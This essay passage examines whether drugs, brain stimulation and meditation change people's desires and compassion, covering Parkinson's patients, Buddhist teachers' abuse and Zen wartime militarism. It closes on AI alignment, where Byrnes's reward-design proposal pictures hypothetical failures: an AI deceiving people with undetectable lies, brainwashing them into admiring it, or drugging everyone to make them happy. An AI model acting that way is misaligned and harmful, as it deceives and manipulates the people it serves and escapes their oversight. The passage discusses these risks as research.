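People take medicines for Parkinson's disease to move more easily, and few expect the drugs to make them want to gamble. By contrast, people who join a psychedelic trial often hope that the drug will change them. If Parkinson's patients do start gambling, their own hopes or a teacher's instructions are unlikely to be the reason, and doctors can often undo the change by lowering a dose or switching off a brain implant. Such cases show fairly directly how acting on the brain systems involved in desire affects people and their concern for others. Their main drawback is that the patients are ill, and illness can also change what people want.

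### Compulsions on Parkinson's medicines

People with Parkinson's disease have too little dopamine. Doctors treat them with levodopa, or with dopamine agonists such as pramipexole and ropinirole, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Amstutz, Michelis and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine* that the agonists act almost entirely on one family of receptors, some of which belong to a circuit involved in seeking rewards. Over several months this circuit can become sensitised and respond excessively to the drug. Since dopamine drives wanting more than liking, a patient may feel a strong urge to gamble without enjoying it much.

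The largest study of these compulsions is DOMINION, published by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues in 2010. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers interviewed 3,090 patients chosen at random from those visiting specialist clinics in the United States and Canada. MDedge's *Parkinson's Tx May Raise Risk of Impulse Control* gives the proportion of patients who had each compulsion at the time.

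| Compulsion | Taking an agonist | Not taking an agonist |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any of these | 17% | 7% |

A single interview misses people who have recovered and people who have yet to develop a compulsion. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years. Among those with no compulsion at the start, an estimated 46 percent developed one within five years. The figure was 52 percent for people who had ever taken an agonist and 12 percent for those who never had, but the second group was so small that its true rate could be anywhere from 5 to 30 percent. Compulsions were more common with higher doses and longer treatment, and they gradually faded after patients stopped taking the agonist. These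 findings make it very likely that the agonists cause most of the compulsions.

Reported rates of particular compulsions depend on how researchers ask about them. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, 15 percent of patients reported compulsive shopping, 12 percent hypersexuality and 4 percent pathological gambling. All three were more common among people taking agonists than among those who had never taken them.

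Patients' earlier characters partly predict who is at risk. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* describes people with Parkinson's as typically cautious, punctual and uninterested in novelty, which made the first reports of gambling surprising. Those who start gambling tend to be more impulsive than other patients and to have a personal or family history of addiction. MDedge reports that in DOMINION, a family history of gambling problems roughly doubled the odds of a compulsion. This partly fits the amplifier view, but the drug seems to amplify susceptibilities that people may never have acted on, which are different from values.

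### Giving that patients could not stop

A few patients developed a compulsion to give. *Reckless generosity in Parkinson's disease* (O'Sullivan, Evans and colleagues, 2010) described three people whose giving became excessive on dopamine agonists. Amstutz and colleagues then saw three more at a hospital in Bern within 18 months.

One patient, a 49-year-old man whose dose of ropinirole had gone up, gave three asylum seekers more than 15,000 Swiss francs, helped them with paperwork and let one of them live in his house. He felt deep compassion for them and did not want to stop, although he was overdrawn and borrowing from his parents. Another, a taxi driver on pramipexole, gave customers free rides and lent some of them thousands of francs. He felt compassion too, but he did not want to lend the money and felt unable to say no.

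The third, a successful businessman, gave his massage therapist about 2.9 million francs over four years. At first he felt sorry for her because she said she would be ruined without his help. Later she sent him several messages a day asking for money, and he kept paying partly in the hope of getting his money back, as a gambler might. He hid the payments from his wife until the couple were days away from eviction.

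The first two men gave less once their doctors cut the agonist or replaced it with levodopa. The businessman's giving continued for five months after he stopped ropinirole.

These men had stronger cravings and gave their money away, whereas the liberation view holds that craving makes people protect what they have. A defender could reply that the taxi driver was giving against his will, so he was not acting from compassion in the Buddhist sense. Buddhaghosa had also warned about pity that turns into distress. This reply is less convincing for the man who helped the asylum seekers, because he gave them time as well as money and approved of doing so. His desire to help seems to have been real, but he had lost the ability to weigh it against his own finances or his parents'.

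All three men had elevated moods, which may explain some of the giving, because people with bipolar disorder also give money away during manic episodes. Their cases were also extreme, and Amstutz and colleagues saw milder increases in generosity in other patients. Nobody knows how many people on these drugs become just a little kinder.

The Bern patients gave to acquaintances at the expense of their families. Similarly, in one experiment with healthy people, women who took a single dose of pramipexole, which increases dopamine activity, shared more money with socially distant people and less with those they were close to. In another experiment that Amstutz and colleagues review, women who took a dopamine blocker also shared less with people close to them, while men shared more. If extra dopamine activity makes women less generous to people they love, blocking dopamine should make them more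 generous. The drugs differ in other ways, but the results do not yet support a simple rule about dopamine and generosity.

Dopamine agonists do not reliably make people kind. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* mentions a patient who maimed and killed dozens of cats after starting ropinirole and stopped after coming off the drug.

### The patient who chose mania

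*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. Three years earlier, surgeons had implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small brain region that helps control movement. The stimulation let him move, but it also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight returned but he could not get out of bed. They found no setting that let him move without making him manic. Leentjens, Horstkötter and De Wert (2017) add that the margin between the two effects had narrowed as his disease progressed.

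The patient could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off and a clear mind, or in a psychiatric hospital with it on, manic but able to look after himself physically. The doctors asked him to choose while it was off, when they judged him competent to decide. He chose to have it on, and they had him legally committed to a psychiatric ward, as he wished.

He may have thought the desires he had when manic were worth accepting so that he could move, without endorsing them. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggests that he may have felt more like himself with the stimulator on, but *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (2026) calls this speculation, because she relies on her own interpretation rather than on anything the patient said.

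Cases this severe are unusual. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* cites an estimate that 4 percent of people with electrodes in this region develop hypomania, a milder form of mania. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* notes that patients' impulse control seemed to improve in some studies.

### A taste for Johnny Cash

A brain implant can also give someone a specific new desire. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Surgeons in Amsterdam placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region that responds to rewards. Within six months of treatment, which also included therapy, his symptoms fell from extremely severe to mild. He felt calm and confident and began to call himself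 "Mr. B. II".

Mr. B. had never cared much about music, and for decades he had preferred the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs. About six months after the operation he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and played almost nothing else for years, without tiring of it. He did not feel compelled to listen, or anxious when he couldn't. But whenever the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites, apparently without noticing that he had stopped playing Cash.

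Mr. B.'s case shows how much a desire can depend on continuing stimulation. His old tastes had survived for years, even though he ignored them whenever the stimulator was working. People who say that meditation has removed a craving could also be wrong to think it has gone for good. Ordinary learning may have shaped his new taste too, since he had to hear the song first, and Mantione and colleagues suggest that Cash's music suited his new self-confidence. They do not report whether he treated his wife or anyone else differently, so the case provides no evidence about compassion.

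### Which version of the patient should decide

The Dutch patient was competent only with the stimulation off, so his doctors knew when to ask him what he wanted. The decision is harder when a patient is competent in both states but wants different things in each. In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D'Sa (2025) imagine Ruth, who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and is then diagnosed with bowel cancer. She understands her options equally well with the device on or off. When it is on, her mood is low and she prefers a simple operation that will leave the cancer in place. When it is off, she feels more hopeful and wants a harder operation that might remove the cancer.

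Meier and D'Sa recommend asking such patients twice, once in each state, and consider five ways to handle a disagreement:

- Doctors could follow the preference she has in her usual state, because she will probably live with the result in that state. But her settings may change.
- They could follow her latest decision, as they do with other patients. She has then had the most time to think, but the device may happen to be in an unusual state that day.
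- They could follow her earliest decision, which she made with the least information.
- They could write down her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other.
- They could change the treatments on offer until she chooses the same one in both states, if medicine allows it.

Showing Ruth her reasons is the most thorough approach and takes the most time. It may still fail because she must read them with the device either on or off, and neither state is neutral. People also tend to experience the effects of stimulation as part of their own reasoning. Meier and D'Sa do not say which approach is best, since that would require settling what makes a preference authentic. They point out that a person with an implant may come to regard its effects as part of who they are.

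Written reasons seem the most useful of the five for someone deliberately changing their desires. The woman who went on retreat could have written down beforehand why her brother mattered to her and how often she meant to call him. In her sixth month she might have dismissed the note as worry, but she would at least have known she was overruling an earlier judgement.

All five approaches concern the patient's own preferences. That is appropriate for bowel surgery, where Ruth's body is at stake. But when a change in desire leads someone to borrow from his parents or lose the family home, the people affected also have reasons to want the change reversed. They may not have the right to decide for him, but a doctor or friend who asks only how he feels about it will miss much of the harm.

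### Antidepressants and not caring

Many people who take antidepressants report emotional blunting, a weakening of both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment* (De las Cuevas, 2026) gives the usual range of estimates as about 40 to over 60 percent. About 60 percent of users reported blunting in one survey of 1,829 people, and 71 percent did in a later survey of 953, but people who feel blunted may be more likely to answer such surveys. Depression can also cause numbness, so the drugs are not always to blame.

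Some patients describe a loss of concern. *Behavioral and emotional adverse events of drugs* summarises interviews with 38 people taking SSRIs, antidepressants such as citalopram and escitalopram. Some spoke of "just not caring" about things that used to matter to them, and had problems with work or money as a result. *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part IV* reports that patients may become indifferent to people who should matter to them. The loss view predicts this, but the patients were describing themselves, and their families may have seen something different.

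To separate the drug from the illness, Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, gave 66 healthy people either escitalopram or a placebo for about 26 days. In one test, volunteers had to learn which option usually paid off and then adjust when the better option changed. The researchers estimated each group's reinforcement sensitivity, meaning how strongly past rewards and penalties guided their choices. In a simple model of this kind, the chance of choosing option A over option B is

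1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (value of A − value of B))),

where s is the sensitivity and e is about 2.718. Suppose experience has taught someone to value A at 0.7 and B at 0.3. With a sensitivity of 5, they choose A 88 percent of the time. With a sensitivity of 2, they choose it only 69 percent of the time, although they have learned exactly the same values.

Sensitivity was about 2.8 lower on escitalopram than on placebo, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 5.3, and a second task also showed a reduction. Langley and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain blunting. But the volunteers' moral judgements and their behaviour in the Ultimatum Game did not reliably change, even though a single dose of citalopram had affected both in earlier experiments. People can apparently become less responsive to rewards without judging right and wrong differently. None of the tests involved looking after anyone,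 so they don't show whether a blunted parent would be slower to comfort a child.

Rütgen, Pletti and colleagues (2019), in *Antidepressant treatment, not depression, leads to reductions in behavioral and neural responses*, came closer to measuring concern. They showed 29 depressed patients and 35 healthy people videos of faces in pain, before the patients began treatment and again three months later. Participants rated how unpleasant the experience was for the person in the video and how unpleasant the video was to watch.

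Before treatment, the patients responded much like the healthy group. After three months on antidepressants, they found the videos less upsetting, and brain regions associated with empathy for pain responded less. They still recognised how much pain the other person was in, and their own pain from electric shocks felt no different. Their scores on a questionnaire about concern for others did not fall (14.7 before, 15.0 after).

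Like Singer's compassion trainees, the patients became less distressed by suffering without any sign of caring less about it. However, the study had no group of depressed patients on a placebo, so recovery from depression, rather than the drug, could have caused the change. The patients whose symptoms improved most also showed the largest drop in distress, which fits that explanation. The study also did not test whether the patients helped anyone, so a defender of the loss view could argue that the questionnaire was too crude to detect a loss of concern.

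Depression can make caring for others very difficult, so treatment may restore more care than emotional blunting removes. *Effects of M-DEPTH model of depression care on maternal depression* reports a trial in which women who received care for depression looked after their babies better than a comparison group in the first six months after birth. The groups showed no reliable difference at 12 or 18 months. The trial tested a whole programme of care, so it cannot show what antidepressants do by themselves. *Healing Together* describes another trial, with 76 depressed mothers and their 135 children, in which the children's outcomes differed depending on which antidepressant their mother took. A drug's effect on a patient's family may therefore depend on more than whether it relieves the depression.

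### Weight-loss drugs and alcohol

Doctors prescribe GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which imitate a gut hormone, for diabetes and obesity. Some patients who took them only to lose weight or control their blood sugar unexpectedly lost interest in alcohol too. Ameisen had taken baclofen for months in the hope of that effect.

Trials have partly confirmed their reports. In the earliest trial, 127 people with alcohol use disorder took either exenatide, an older drug of this type, or a placebo for 26 weeks. Only 58 finished, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* (2026). Exenatide did not reduce drinking overall, though it weakened the brain's response to pictures of alcohol and may have helped people with obesity.

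Semaglutide looks more promising. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025), people on low doses drank less in a laboratory test, had fewer drinks on the days they drank and reported weaker cravings than people on placebo. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, an editorial from September 2026, reports that later semaglutide trials have found fewer heavy-drinking days, though results vary by measure. There is less evidence on other cravings. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* (2026) reports that most studies have looked at alcohol and nicotine, and that trials with other addictive drugs are under way.

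Researchers do not yet know whether these drugs weaken wanting in general. Patients may drink less because alcohol has become less rewarding, because they have lost weight, or because the medicine makes them feel sick. The participants in the 2025 trial lost about 5 percent of their body weight. Their depression scores did not change compared with placebo, which is some evidence that the drug had not reduced their pleasure in other parts of life.

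None of these trials seems to have measured concern for others, which is a missed opportunity. They offer an unusually clean test of the liberation view because the drugs reduce craving without any lessons in kindness, and many participants get a placebo. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026) lists several more trials that measure craving or drinking. Researchers could easily add a donation task and a short interview with a relative. They would have to account for the fact that someone who drinks less is usually easier to live with, whether or not they have become more compassionate.

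### Insight during the change and judgement afterwards

Some patients do not see that anything is wrong. The Dutch patient did not until his doctors adjusted the stimulation. Howard Weiss, a neurologist in Baltimore, told MDedge that compulsions in Parkinson's often go undiagnosed because patients deny or minimise them. But patients may also know more about their compulsions than their doctors do. In *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease*, 67 percent of patients with compulsions told researchers that they had more than one, while only 17 percent of medical records mentioned more than one. Shame could explain both observations, since patients may be more willing to admit compulsions on a questionnaire than to their neurologist.

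Insight does not always give people control. The taxi driver in Bern knew he did not want to lend money but lent it anyway. In Frankfurt's terms, he was like the unwilling addict. The man who supported the asylum seekers was more like the willing addict, although he said his giving was excessive and agreed to a lower dose. If his doctors had asked only whether he was happy to be generous, they would have had no reason to change his prescription.

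People often judge a change differently once it has lasted a while or ended. De las Cuevas notes that a patient may welcome blunting during a crisis and resent it a year later, when there is no pain left to dull. The businessman could not explain his behaviour and eventually took legal action against the massage therapist. His later judgement deserves more weight than his judgement while he was giving her money, because by then he knew what the payments had cost him and his wife, and the therapist was no longer pressing him for money.

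But people do not always judge better after a reversal, because stopping a treatment returns them to their earlier state, which may also distort their judgement. A mother whose depression returns after she stops her tablets may decide that she was deluded to think her children needed her. She has experienced both conditions and is judging after the reversal, but she was right when she was well.

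## What revered teachers and Zen institutions did with their training

Several revered Buddhist teachers have harmed their students, and many Zen masters supported a war of conquest. Their conduct is a hard test for the liberation view, because if practice frees compassion, the change should be easiest to see in people who have practised for most of their lives. A doctor can lower the dose when a medicine makes a Parkinson's patient reckless, but students of a religious teacher often depend on that teacher to notice when something goes wrong, and may have nowhere to turn if the teacher is the problem.

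### Sogyal Lakar's inner circle

Sogyal Lakar, whose students called him Sogyal Rinpoche, was a Tibetan teacher who founded Rigpa, an international Buddhist organisation. In July 2017 eight former students accused him of physical, sexual and emotional abuse. Rigpa's British and American branches hired the law firm Lewis Silkin to investigate. Baxter (2018), in *Report to the Boards of Trustees*, drew on evidence from 22 witnesses and upheld an allegation if it was more likely than not to be true, a lower standard than criminal courts apply.

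Baxter concluded that Sogyal had seriously abused some members of his inner circle, who dressed him, cooked for him and massaged him to sleep, typically without pay. Thirteen witnesses, including senior students who still belonged to Rigpa, said he had hit them. One said he had beaten her more than 200 times in about four years. Some women described sexual acts that they had not wanted but felt unable to refuse. Baxter did not uphold some allegations, including one that Sogyal had had sexual relationships with girls under 16, for which there was too little evidence. Sogyal, who had cancer, said he was too ill for an interview but wrote that he had never intended to harm or exploit anyone. He did not deny the allegations, but Baxter did not treat this as an admission.

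Rigpa's senior students explained Sogyal's behaviour as "crazy wisdom" or "skilful means", in which a teacher does something strange or upsetting to expose a student's ego. Some examples were harmless, such as sending a student up a mountain to see whether the sun had set. Baxter allowed that some of the violence might have been part of a teaching, but found that Sogyal also hit attendants for no particular reason after arguing with a girlfriend. That looks like ordinary anger, since a lesson designed for a student should not depend on the state of the teacher's relationships.

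The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, later found misconduct and mismanagement at the British branch. It disqualified one former trustee and removed another. Sogyal had retired in August 2017 and died two years later, according to Rigpa UK's *Safeguarding & Governance Report*. The branch's trustees have since apologised to the eight students and to others who came forward.

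### Sakyong Mipham and Joshu Sasaki

Sakyong Mipham inherited the leadership of Shambhala, another international Buddhist community, from his father. In February 2019 Shambhala (2019) released the findings of Selina Bath, an investigator at the Canadian law firm Wickwire Holm. Bath completed three investigations, two of them into claims against Mipham. She found that in 2011, while drunk, he had kissed and groped a student at a party without her consent. He admitted the kiss. In the other case, she found that he had probably tried to have sex with a student, which she considered misconduct, but made no finding of sexual assault. She found no evidence for that student's claim that he had had sex with teenagers. Mipham denied the student's sexual allegations in a sworn statement. Eight more people reported sexual misconduct by him, but Bath did not formally investigate their reports.

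Joshu Sasaki was a Japanese Zen master who had taught in the United States for about 50 years. When he was 105, a former monk named Eshu Martin accused him in an open letter, *Everybody Knows* (2012), of groping women during private interviews and interfering in his students' marriages. An independent council of Zen teachers then listened to people who said Sasaki had harmed them. According to Tebbe (2013), in *Joshu Sasaki and the Challenge of Sex Scandals in the Zen Community*, the council heard that the sexual contact often began in sanzen, the private meeting between a Zen student and teacher, and some people reported coercion.

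GetReligion's *Westernized Zen and the art of hiding sexual abuse* (2013) mentions allegations that Sasaki abused perhaps hundreds of people. The number is only alleged, but there is little doubt about the general pattern. Lion's Roar quotes a letter in which Sasaki's senior disciples say they "cannot deny these accusations" and that their attempts to correct him had failed. Of the three cases, his is the hardest for defenders of the liberation view to explain, because he entered Zen training as a boy and never left it.

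### How students learned to ignore their own judgement

Shambhala taught its students to see Mipham as a perfect being. When he groped a woman at a party, she wondered whether he was testing her. Many of Sogyal's students believed they had a sacred bond with him, called samaya, which forbade them to criticise him. He taught that people who broke it would go to the worst of the hells and endanger their families.

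A former Rigpa instructor told Baxter that a common meditation instruction, to let go of thoughts and feelings as they arise, had made matters worse. When Sogyal humiliated someone in public, students treated their disgust as one more feeling to let go of, and so ignored a good reason to object. In August 2016 he punched a nun in the stomach in front of several hundred people, and nobody protested. The next day a senior student read out a letter in which the nun said the punch was part of her training. This is some of the clearest support in the human record for the loss view, since the students became calmer about an assault and did less for the victim.

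They also had reasons to stay silent that had nothing to do with meditation. One witness said leaving would have damaged her relationship with a close relative who belonged to Rigpa. Some attendants slept about three hours a night, which would make it hard for anyone to think clearly.

Rigpa's managers had known of complaints for decades. In 1992 a trustee resigned after hearing from women who said Sogyal had abused them, and sent the Dalai Lama a copy of a ten-page letter about it. In July 1994 the former trustee read an 18-page statement to senior students. According to another trustee who was there, one of them asked, "is any of this information out there anywhere?" More than 20 years later, Baxter asked the same person whether a student who had been sexually assaulted by a guru could ever go to the police, and the person replied, "I don't know".

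Some of the monks around Sasaki tried to protect women from him. In emails by Lesage and Malone (2012), a former student recalls that monks decided to warn every new female student that Sasaki might grope her. But the warnings also allowed a dangerous teacher to stay. Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, quotes a woman who openly confronted him in the 1980s and found that hardly anyone in the community would have anything to do with her afterwards.

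### Zen masters and the Japanese army

The historian and Zen priest Brian Victoria showed in *Zen at War* (1997) that many leading Zen teachers had supported Japanese militarism up to 1945. He returns to their statements in *An Ethical Critique of Wartime Zen* (2015) and asks whether teachers who used several Buddhist ideas to justify killing can have been enlightened.

Some Zen teachers described killing as compassion. Yasutani Haku'un, who later taught many Americans, wrote in a 1943 book that a Buddhist at war should fight hard, "killing as many as possible". He thought that sparing an enemy who ought to die would break the precept against taking life. He told soldiers to swallow their tears as they killed, so he was not asking them to be callous. The same book claims that there is a Jewish conspiracy to dominate the world. Shaku Sōen, a Zen abbot, had made a similar argument in a 1904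 reply to Tolstoy, writing that war was necessary to bring incompatible things into harmony.

Others relied on the teaching that there is no self. Damien Keown, a scholar of Buddhist ethics whom Victoria interviewed, explains their reasoning that if individual selves do not exist, killing harms no one. Keown calls this sophistry, but it shows the danger critics saw in Śāntideva's argument that suffering has no owner.

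Non-attachment also had a military use, because a soldier who does not cling to his life is easier to send to his death. In 1939 Yasutani's teacher, Harada Sōgaku, wrote that a soldier who marches and shoots when ordered displays the highest wisdom. In 1944 he told all one hundred million Japanese to prepare to die with honour. Like the Jesuit manual on obedience, his advice was to give up one's own will without asking whether the person giving the orders deserved obedience.

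### The dispute over D. T. Suzuki

Victoria also criticised D. T. Suzuki, the writer who did most to make Zen popular in the West. Kemmyō Taira Satō, a Pure Land Buddhist priest who worked under Suzuki in the 1960s, defends him in *D. T. Suzuki and the Question of War* (2008). Satō accepts that Japanese Buddhists were complicit in the war and thinks they should repent, but he argues that Suzuki opposed it.

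His best evidence is Suzuki's private letters. In February 1940 Suzuki wrote that Japan's "New Order in East Asia" had come to nothing and that leaders had sacrificed the people to an ideology. In August 1941 he predicted that the war would bring Japan to the brink of destruction. Former students also remembered him telling conscripts at his university to come home alive, even if that meant becoming prisoners of war. In 1943 he wrote in a Buddhist newspaper that Zen never teaches anyone to throw their life away.

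In *The "Negative Side" of D. T. Suzuki's Relationship to War*, Victoria (2010) admits to presenting only one side. He notes that when Japan attacked the Russian fleet in February 1904, Suzuki called the victory "a brilliant start". Suzuki also translated Sōen's defence of that war into English. Satō and Kirchner (2010) reply in *Brian Victoria and the Question of Scholarship* that Victoria has dropped some of his main charges and misrepresents what he quotes. For example, Victoria quotes Suzuki urging Buddhists in 1943 to join an "ideological struggle for the culture of East Asia", and takes this as enthusiasm for the war. But in the next paragraph of the same text, Suzuki says that a cultural struggle does not mean pinning an opponent to the ground, and that Japan should accept Western culture.

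Satō is convincing about Suzuki's private opinion in the 1940s and about the quotations. But Victoria's later article reports that in June 1941 Suzuki published an essay in the army's leading journal for officers, saying that one should "abandon life and rush ahead". Two months later he made his prediction about Japan's destruction in a letter to a former student. The letter shows that he was not enthusiastic about the war, but the officers could read only the essay.

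Satō also thinks that meditation in general reaches a state of mind prior to any distinction between good and evil, and is therefore "value-neutral". In his view, it can reduce selfishness when combined with an ethical code, but someone who misuses it may kill without guilt. This is close to the argument about the mindful sniper. Victoria objects that in an early discourse the Buddha refuses to praise meditation by a person obsessed with ill will. But this passage seems to support Satō, because it implies that such a person can meditate deeply.

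Zen institutions took decades to apologise. The Sōtō school published a statement of repentance in 1992, and Myōshinji, the largest branch of the Rinzai school, apologised in 2001. In 2000 Kubota Ji'un, who led the organisation Yasutani had founded, expressed "heartfelt regret" for his teacher's errors. Victoria notes that the apology appeared on the group's website only in English and later disappeared. In a later note to *Zen Holy War?* (1997), Baran writes that American Zen students mostly ignored Victoria's book at first.

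### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo combined nearly all the methods of changing desire. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, began as a yoga teacher in the 1980s. His most committed followers gave up their families and possessions, meditated for long hours, ate and slept little, and took LSD that the group made itself. In March 1995 members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Asahara had taught that an advanced practitioner could do people a kindness by killing them before they accumulated more bad karma, which resembles Yasutani's idea of compassionate killing.

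Most of Aum's thousands of members took no part in the attack, so these practices do not by themselves turn people into murderers. Those who took part lived under a leader who controlled their money, their sleep and much of what they heard about the outside world. Nobody can tell from one group how much the drugs and austerities added to the effect of that control.

### The missing comparison

These cases refute the claim that deep practice guarantees good conduct, since one clear counterexample is enough to do so. Sasaki and Harada are both good candidates. Sogyal and Mipham are less certain, because the investigators did not try to establish how much either man had practised, and a title is poor evidence of training.

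The cases do not show that practice makes people worse, because nobody knows whether senior Buddhist teachers sexually abuse students more often than priests, coaches and therapists with similar power abuse people in their care. A lower rate among Buddhist teachers might mean that practice had protected some students, while a higher rate might mean that practice had done harm, or that Buddhist communities attract or shelter abusers. Scandals are a poor basis for estimating these rates because investigations focus on teachers suspected of misconduct, and many abusers escape notice. Sasaki's community, for example, kept his conduct largely private for decades.

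A teacher with devoted followers and no supervisor has opportunities for abuse that most people never get, and many untrained people would take them. A fair comparison would therefore need trained and untrained leaders who have equal power and face equally strict rules. Practice might still contribute to abuse indirectly, by attracting reverence or making a teacher feel spiritually superior.

The war offers a rough comparison of this kind. Satō says that Pure Land and Nichiren Buddhists were complicit too, and Victoria notes that Satō's Pure Land sect rejects meditation as reliance on one's own power. Meditation is therefore not needed to explain why Japanese Buddhists supported the war. *Is Zen Buddhism?* (Loy, 1995) cites Winston King's similar point that Christians turned Jesus's command to love one's enemies into a reason for crusades. The comparison does not support the liberation view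 either. If long meditation made people much more compassionate, Zen masters should have been noticeably more reluctant than Pure Land priests to support the killing, and there is no sign that they were.

The amplifier view fits the war better, at least as a claim about groups. These masters lived in a nationalist country, and their training seems to have given them new arguments for what most people around them already believed. But ordinary social pressure alone could explain that. Kono Taitsū, a former chief administrator of Myōshinji, thinks many of them knew the war was wrong but lacked the courage to say so.

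### Whether the offenders were truly awakened

Many Buddhists reply that a person who abuses students or celebrates killing cannot be awakened. Keown says that in the Theravāda tradition an arahant is psychologically incapable of breaking the precepts, because awakening transforms a person's character as well as their understanding. Bernie Glassman, an American Zen teacher from a Jewish background, disagreed in the case of Yasutani, saying that anyone whose definition of enlightenment excluded anti-Semitism should change the definition. The Pure Land priest David Brazier answered that his own definition did exclude it.

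Zen teachers have also sought intermediate positions. Bodhin Kjolhede, an abbot in the American Zen lineage of Harada and Yasutani, says that enlightenment comes in many degrees and that deep faults can persist through all of them except perhaps the last. Kono says it is hard to stay enlightened for twenty-four hours a day. Victoria replies that in this case the lapse lasted more than fifty years. Kubota tries to separate Yasutani's Buddhism from his politics, but Yasutani had presented killing the enemy as a Buddhist requirement.

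The reply that the offenders were not truly awakened may be correct, but it is circular if their conduct is the only evidence for it. If good conduct is part of what "awakened" means, then awakened people behave well by definition, and whether meditation produces such people remains an open question.

To avoid this, defenders would have to say who is awakened before looking at how they behave. Zen already has a way to do this, since masters certify their students' awakening. Sōen received his certificate at about 25. If certified masters turn out to treat people no better than others do, certification does not identify compassionate people. If a school later decides that a master was never awakened, it also casts doubt on the certificates he issued and on the judgement of whoever certified him. Kjolhede's version is easier to test. If awakening comes in degrees, more awakened teachers should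 abuse their power less often than equally powerful teachers who are less awakened.

Rigpa's students made the same circular argument in reverse. They assumed that Sogyal was awakened, so they took whatever he did as skilful. A student who meets a new teacher cannot know whether either assumption is true, and Sasaki's closest disciples stayed with him for decades. Rules that do not depend on a teacher's inner state are safer. After the complaint against Sogyal, Rigpa adopted a code of conduct under which students may say no to a guru.

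## How far the human record bears on AI systems that modify themselves

People harmed by a religious teacher can leave or go to the police, but people harmed by a very powerful AI system that had changed its own motives for the worse might be able to do neither. Several writers have looked to humans for clues about how to keep such a system's concern for others stable, but they disagree about what to copy. Steven Byrnes, who explained awakening as a change in the brain's model of itself, wants to adapt the innate drives that make people kind. Ruben Laukkonen and his colleagues want to build in what they think meditators discover. Others have argued that looking inwards keeps values stable, or that an AI without a sense of self might not want to change itself.

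### Sympathy and pride as rewards

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) writes about a hypothetical future AI that learns the way he thinks the human brain does. Programmers would write its reward function, the code that scores what happens and so shapes what the system comes to want. Innate drives are the human counterpart.

Byrnes thinks two of those drives are worth adapting. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about you. In an earlier post, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes gives the example of talking to Zoe. If she seems pleased, he feels good, so he comes to want her to like him and what he does. People also learn to imagine how those they admire would see them, and so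 take pride in being honest or helpful even when alone. Byrnes would leave out the matching drives towards enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

Neither Sympathy Reward nor Approval Reward would be safe by itself. An AI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, because that would make them feel good. Approval Reward should counteract this by making the AI respect social norms and people's own preferences. But an AI with only Approval Reward might brainwash people into admiring it.

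Sympathy Reward also has a weakness that Epictetus saw in the father who ran away from his sick daughter. If someone's pain is unpleasant to think about, one way to feel better is to stop thinking about them, and Byrnes notes that people constantly do this. An AI might similarly come to disregard some people's feelings.

His plan is hard to reconcile with the liberation view, because pride is a form of self-concern that monks spend years trying to lose. If pride helps keep people honest, losing it could make them worse. In Hafenbrack's experiments, people who felt less guilty after meditating also did less to make amends, which gives that worry some support.

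### Byrnes's argument with himself

To test the plan, Byrnes writes a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist begins with the theory that people mostly act to gain prestige, then turns to Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, and this deters him because he might really get caught. A superintelligent AI could think of lies that nobody would detect. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation only among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another.

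The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to someone who can never catch them, such as a cartoon character. Nobody who tries to live up to a cartoon character's standards has any reason to brainwash it. The pessimist answers that pride still needs occasional contact with real people, because those who are isolated or have unchecked power go off the rails. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. (Lee's government detained opponents without trial, and they might have disagreed.)

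The optimist then examines Byrnes's honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, yet he openly disagrees with people who will think less of him for it, so he seems to care more about being honest than about being liked. The optimist concludes that such motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only in the right conditions. He thinks an AI's pride in honesty is more likely to last if it grows out of something the AI already enjoys, such as resolving its own confusion, than if it grows out of a wish to please someone.

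The misconduct of revered teachers supports the pessimistic view. Sogyal's students, for example, approved of almost everything he did, so he could not learn from their approval that he was hurting them. Byrnes's honesty is evidence for the optimistic view, but it is a single case that relies on his own account of his motives, and other people have usually been able to check what he says.

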